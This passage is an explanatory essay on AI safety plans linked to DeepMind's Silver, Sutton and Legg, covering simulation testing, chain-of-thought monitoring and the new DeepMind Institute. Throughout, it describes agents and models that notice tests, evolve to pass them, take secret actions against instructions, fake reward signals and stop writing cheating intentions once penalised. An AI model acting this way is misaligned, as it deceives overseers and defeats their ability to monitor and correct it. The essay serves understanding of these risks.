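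Good researchers would think of this and lower the value of the trade on purpose. An agent that still left its neighbour alone, even though it lost 1 unit of reward a day by doing so, would be much better evidence. Unfortunately, reinforcement learning makes such an agent harder to find, because further training tends to remove behaviour that gives up reward. The kindness will probably last only if it is rewarded. Then somebody has to define kindness well enough that a very capable agent can't satisfy the definition in some horrible way, and the agent has to learn to value kindness itself rather than something that merely accompanied it in training.

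Observing agents also doesn't settle what to do about a bad result. The natural response is to change the reward and train again, and a company under pressure may repeat this until an agent passes. If a company trains 20 dangerous agents in turn, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing the observation period, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The company can reduce this risk by reserving some simulated worlds for a final test and using them only once.

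### From the simulation to the world

Even an honest, well-run test in simulation covers only the situations its designers put into it. The coin game was a simulation, and its agent seemed to be pursuing the coin until researchers thought to move it.

Developers have a standard method for carrying skills over from simulation to reality. They vary the simulation so much that the real world looks like one more variation. In 2019 OpenAI used this method to train the software for a robot hand that turned the faces of a Rubik's Cube. The software learned entirely in simulation, where the researchers kept changing things such as friction and the size of the cube. The real hand solved the cube about 60 per cent of the time from easier starting positions and 20 per cent from the hardest.

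That success rate was impressive for a robot, but it would be terrible for avoiding harm to people. The hand's failures were also obvious, because it dropped the cube. If an agent's consideration for weaker agents didn't carry over from simulation to the real world, people might not find out until the agent had both the opportunity and a reason to act badly.

Sutton is sceptical of simulators for reasons unrelated to safety. He has cofounded his own company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two hold the "big world hypothesis" that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent therefore has to keep updating its picture of the world for as long as it operates.

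If they are right, Silver's safety argument has two problems. The simulation will leave out much that matters, and an agent that keeps learning after it leaves will gradually become a different agent from the one the researchers watched. A superlearner is supposed to learn endlessly, so no set of observations could certify it as permanently safe. Researchers could repeat the tests on copies of the agent every week, which would help with slow changes.

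### Would the agent know?

The plan assumes that the agent behaves in the simulation as it would elsewhere. Language models already give reason to doubt a similar assumption about tests of their own behaviour, because they sometimes write that they may be in a test. In 2024, for example, Anthropic checked whether Claude 3 Opus could find a sentence about pizza toppings hidden among unrelated documents. The model found it and wrote that someone might have put it there to see whether it was paying attention.

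Such a remark doesn't show that the model behaves differently in tests. The model may consider the possibility that it is in a test without believing it, or believe it and still act as it always does. But when a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would behave outside a test.

The problem applies only partly to Silver's agents. Language models know that AI safety tests exist and what they tend to look like, because they have read a great deal about them. An agent trained without human data would lack that knowledge, and if it had known only the simulation, it would have no more reason than most people to suspect that it was being watched. This is a real advantage of Silver's approach, and perhaps the best argument for running such tests on a superlearner rather than a language model.

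It may not last, however. A system can react to a test without knowing what a test is. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes a case in which the biologist Charles Ofria was studying simple self-copying programs that evolved inside a computer. Ofria wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so whenever one mutated, he measured its speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it had become faster. The speeds began to rise anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs. He then made the test inputs as random as the normal ones, but some programs still got through by using their faster methods only part of the time.

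Those programs had no language and made no plans. Selection kept whichever ones got past the test, and training an agent repeatedly until it passes could also select for whatever behavior gets it past the test.

A superlearner might also work out by reasoning that it is in a simulation. Huang and Lin imagine a machine that "derives the laws of physics from first principles". In a simulated world, those laws are a computer program with rounding errors and shortcuts, which an agent able to surpass human science might well notice. Agents in much simpler simulations have often found and exploited bugs in the physics.

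Researchers would then have a harder time than people who test language models, who can often learn what a model suspects by reading its reasoning. Silver and Sutton expect experiential agents to find better ways to think than human language, and an agent that reasoned in a form people couldn't read could suspect a test without anyone knowing. Researchers would have to look for signs of suspicion in its internal workings, or compare its behaviour across worlds that differed only in how artificial they looked.

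Keeping the agent ignorant of the outside world would preserve Silver's advantage for longer, but it conflicts with the company's purpose. Huang and Lin hope for new medicines, materials and computers. An agent that didn't know people exist could do a lot of mathematics, but it could hardly design medicines for them.

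## Shane Legg's position and the DeepMind Institute

Legg's plan for safe AI depends on people being able to read an agent's reasoning, which may be impossible with the kind of agent Silver wants to build. Legg wants an agent to think through the ethics of its options before it acts, and he wants people to be able to check that thinking. He signed the 2023 statement, as Hassabis and Silver did. He was already worried about extinction before DeepMind existed, when he was working on a mathematical theory of intelligence.

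### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Marcus Hutter, who supervised his doctorate, wanted a definition that would apply equally well to people, animals and machines. They settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which Buteau quotes in *Lessons from Shane Legg*. In 2007 they turned it into a formula:

intelligence of agent π = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

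- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for the most.

No program can calculate K in general, so the formula is a theoretical ideal. It also leaves the programming language unspecified, and the length of the shortest program depends on that language. Suppose the shortest program for a maze is 2 bits long and the shortest for a card game is 4, which gives them weights of 1/4 and 1/16. Agent A earns 0.5 in the maze and 0.9 in the card game, while agent B earns 0.7 and 0.2. On these two environments A scores about 0.181 and B about 0.188, so B counts as slightly more intelligent. In a language where the two lengths are swapped, A scores about 0.256 and B about 0.094.

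In late 2023, Legg discussed this problem with Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. He called it unresolved and said he had come to see human intelligence, in the kind of environment humans live in, as the natural reference point.

Legg's formula works with any reward. An agent could score very highly while pursuing a goal that would kill everyone, so nothing in his theory supports the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine will also be kind.

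### How likely, and how soon

In June 2011, an interviewer on the forum LessWrong asked Legg about badly built AI. Legg put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and called AI his number one risk for the century. That range is very wide, but it is more informative than Hassabis's "non-zero". Legg does not seem to have published a newer estimate of the extinction risk.

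He is much more precise about when AGI will arrive, and he distinguishes two levels. *Minimal AGI* is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. *Full AGI* can do everything human minds can do, including developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. In a late 2025 interview with Hannah Fry, summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it.

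To decide whether a system qualifies, Legg would first give it a broad set of tests on which people's scores are known. A team would then try hard to find an ordinary cognitive task that people can do and the system can't. If the team failed, he told Patel, he would conclude that "we're probably there".

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Legg told the *Financial Times* that such claims were premature. According to TVBS's *DeepMind共同創辦人警告AI發展不能超越安全 籲審慎看待AGI*, he doubted that Astra could do most economically valuable cognitive work, which is OpenAI's own standard for AGI, and kept his forecast at 50 per cent.

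Legg also told the *Financial Times* that AI's capabilities must not advance faster than the controls on it. Dario Amodei had just called on the industry to slow, but not pause, its releases of frontier models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that Legg called the idea "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", but said it needed more work on the practical details. This is milder than the conditional support for a pause that Hassabis expressed in January, and it does not commit Google to any action.

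### Thinking before acting

Legg told Patel that trying to contain or limit a really capable system is "probably not a winning strategy", and that developers therefore have to make it ethical from the start. He bases his approach on how a person facing a hard moral decision calms down, lists the options, works out what each would lead to and asks which is right. Psychologists call this slow, deliberate thinking System 2, and quick, automatic thinking System 1.

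A language model that gives the first answer it generates is using something like System 1. Training on human ratings improves those first answers, but Legg, who helped develop the method, compared it to training oneself out of a bad habit. The training corrects the model at many separate points and leaves gaps between them.

He presented the plan that December in a short talk, *System Two Safety* (Legg, 2023). He suggested that the best way to build a safe AGI might be "to do the obvious thing" and invited the audience to tell him why this was a terrible idea. His standard for safety was the conduct of a competent, highly ethical person.

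Suppose a hospital asks an agent to shorten its waiting list for operations. The plans the agent generates include opening a clinic on Saturdays and removing from the list every patient who hasn't answered a letter.

The agent first needs a good world model to predict what each option would do. Removing patients who haven't answered shortens the list faster, but some of them are too ill to answer. An agent that fails to predict this will treat removing them as harmless, however good its ethics are. Legg expects language models to supply most of this knowledge, because predicting text well requires understanding a lot about the world. The risk is greatest with actions unlike anything in the training data.

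The agent also needs to understand human ethics well enough to see that abandoning sick people is wrong. Legg thought developers could specify the values if they wanted fairly normal human ones, according to *What are your thoughts on Shane Legg's System Two Safety*, a summary of the talk. But his DeepMind colleague Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher, argued in 2020 that the central difficulty is who gets to choose the values, because reasonable people in a free society disagree about them. Huxiu's *当资本与政治争夺AI，谁有权决定它相信什么？* (2026) adds that Gabriel thinks current methods are better suited to moral theories that add up benefits than to theories based on rights or virtue. In the hospital example, adding up benefits might favour removing a few patients if many others got their operations sooner.

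Then the agent has to deliberate and act on its conclusion. Patel objected that people who worry about alignment expect a powerful system to predict consequences very well, but fear that it will care about the wrong ones. Legg answered that the system needs a really good understanding of ethics and that people must tell it which values to follow.

That doesn't fully answer the objection. A fraudster may understand honesty well, and Byrnes makes the same point about machines with his ice-cream queue comparison. Legg says developers should set the system up to choose the most ethical option, but that requires getting a chosen goal into the system, a problem MIRI calls inner alignment and considers unsolved.

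Some evidence suggests that deliberation helps. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British safety organisation, trained models to recall written rules against deception and reason about them before acting. In their tests, OpenAI's o3 model took secret actions against its instructions 13 per cent of the time before this training and 0.4 per cent afterwards. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that treating a scenario as a possible test reduced bad behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

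Legg's plan also has a timing problem. He expected future models to reach human-level world knowledge and reasoning as a matter of course, which leaves people to supply the values. A system could therefore become good at planning before anyone had given it reliable ethics. Legg is right that a profoundly ethical agent has to be very capable, but a laboratory could use this point to justify building capable systems first.

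Commenters on *Shane Legg's necessary properties for every AGI safety plan* also objected that laboratories were already doing roughly what Legg proposed, and that an aligned AI of about human level would not solve the problem because someone else could still build a dangerous one.

### Can people trust what they read?

People inspect a model's deliberation by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In July 2025 Legg and researchers from several rival laboratories co-signed a paper on this, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). It points out that today's language models have to use written reasoning as a scratch pad on hard enough tasks, so a complicated plan to misbehave will often show up there. The paper calls this a fragile opportunity for safety and says that monitoring misses some misbehaviour.

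A model can also leave things out. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers gave models hints about the answers to questions and measured how often a model that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The researchers then trained models in settings where a hint led to a wrong answer that still earned reward. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

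These hints were simple enough to use without writing anything down, so the figures probably understate how much of an elaborate plan a monitor would see. Even a low rate can be useful against a repeated fault, though a monitor has only one chance to catch a single irreversible act. If each fault has an independent 25 per cent chance of showing in the reasoning, and a monitor reads everything, the chance of catching at least one of ten faults is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. If each has a 2 per cent chance, that falls to about 18 per cent.

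Developers can easily damage this source of evidence. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning showed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model went on cheating but stopped writing the intention down. Developers who want to rely on a model's reasoning therefore have to avoid training away the parts they don't like.

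### Reading thoughts or adjusting rewards

Silver and Sutton would let an agent act, measure the results, and adjust its reward if the user was unhappy, whereas Legg would have the agent judge an action before taking it. When the fitness agent strapped the user's tracker to a paint shaker, the reward function received only the faked readings. A monitor that read "attach the tracker to the machine" in the agent's plan would have detected the cheating immediately, before the user's sleep suffered.

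Reading an agent's reasoning could also show whether it behaves well because it cares about people or because it is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. The user would rate both kinds of agent the same, which is the hardest problem for adjustable rewards.

The disadvantage of Legg's plan is that it works only if the agent keeps thinking in a language people understand. Silver and Sutton consider human language a poor medium for thought, and rewarding an agent only for results does nothing to keep its reasoning readable. If Silver and Sutton are right, a laboratory that insists on readable reasoning may fall behind one that doesn't.

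Legg does agree with Silver that imitating people is not enough for real creativity, and he told Patel that AlphaGo found move 37 by searching through possibilities. He would add search to a model that has already learned from human text and so has some knowledge of ethics to reason with. Developers would probably still train it by reinforcement learning, so a badly chosen reward could corrupt its reasoning too. They could combine the two plans by reading the agent's reasoning while users correct its reward.

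### The DeepMind Institute

On 16 September 2026 Google and Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI and its effects on society. Legg is its managing editor and leads it with Hassabis and James Manyika. The three wrote that they created it because society needs broad debate "to arrive at a consensus" on the challenges and opportunities, as Curi (2026) reports in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*. They also expect contributors to disagree and change their minds.

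Their launch essay uses Hassabis's definition of AGI, which is close to what Legg calls full AGI. They accept that current systems fail at some basic tasks but "expect those gaps to be closed soon", according to Constantin. They name cyberattacks and biological threats as present safety concerns, and possible loss of control over self-improving systems as a future one. The opening pieces also include Hassabis's July essay on a standards body.

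Of the opening essays, *The case for reasoning transparency*, by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, is the closest to Legg's proposal. In the summary on the DeepMind Institute's home page, they describe the chain of thought as a window through which people can watch for scheming and deception, and urge developers to keep it open. TVBS reports that they also criticised OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra as a possible sign of a worrying decline. They think competition may give companies less reason to be open about their models and that regulation could help. Hassabis's standards body is one option, since its testers would check that reasoning was readable. In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholar Christoph Winter (2026) argues that developers must not make AI more capable in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinise it.

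Other contributors discuss more than the dangers of AI. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave (2026) argues that people need to decide what kind of society they want as well as avert apocalypse. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive as a society of agents instead of a single mind.

That would make Legg's inspections harder. At the hospital, one agent might set a short deadline for answering letters, a second might remove the patients who missed it, and a third might report a shorter list. Each agent could give a sensible reason for its step, so a monitor would have to read all three together to see that the hospital was abandoning sick people.

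The Institute has attracted little published criticism so far, but an obvious question is whether it is independent. All three directors hold senior posts at Google or Alphabet, though according to a disclaimer on the home page, the essays do not represent Google's official view. That leaves researchers free to criticise a rival's release, and perhaps Google's own, but it also leaves Google free to ignore their recommendations. The safety board that Hassabis failed to get was supposed to be independent of Google, while the Institute has no say over what the company builds or releases.

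Nine days after the launch, the researcher Ajeya Cotra raised a more basic problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Without a settled method, Legg's rule that capabilities must not outrun safety is hard to apply, because neither a laboratory nor its critics can show whether it is keeping to the rule.
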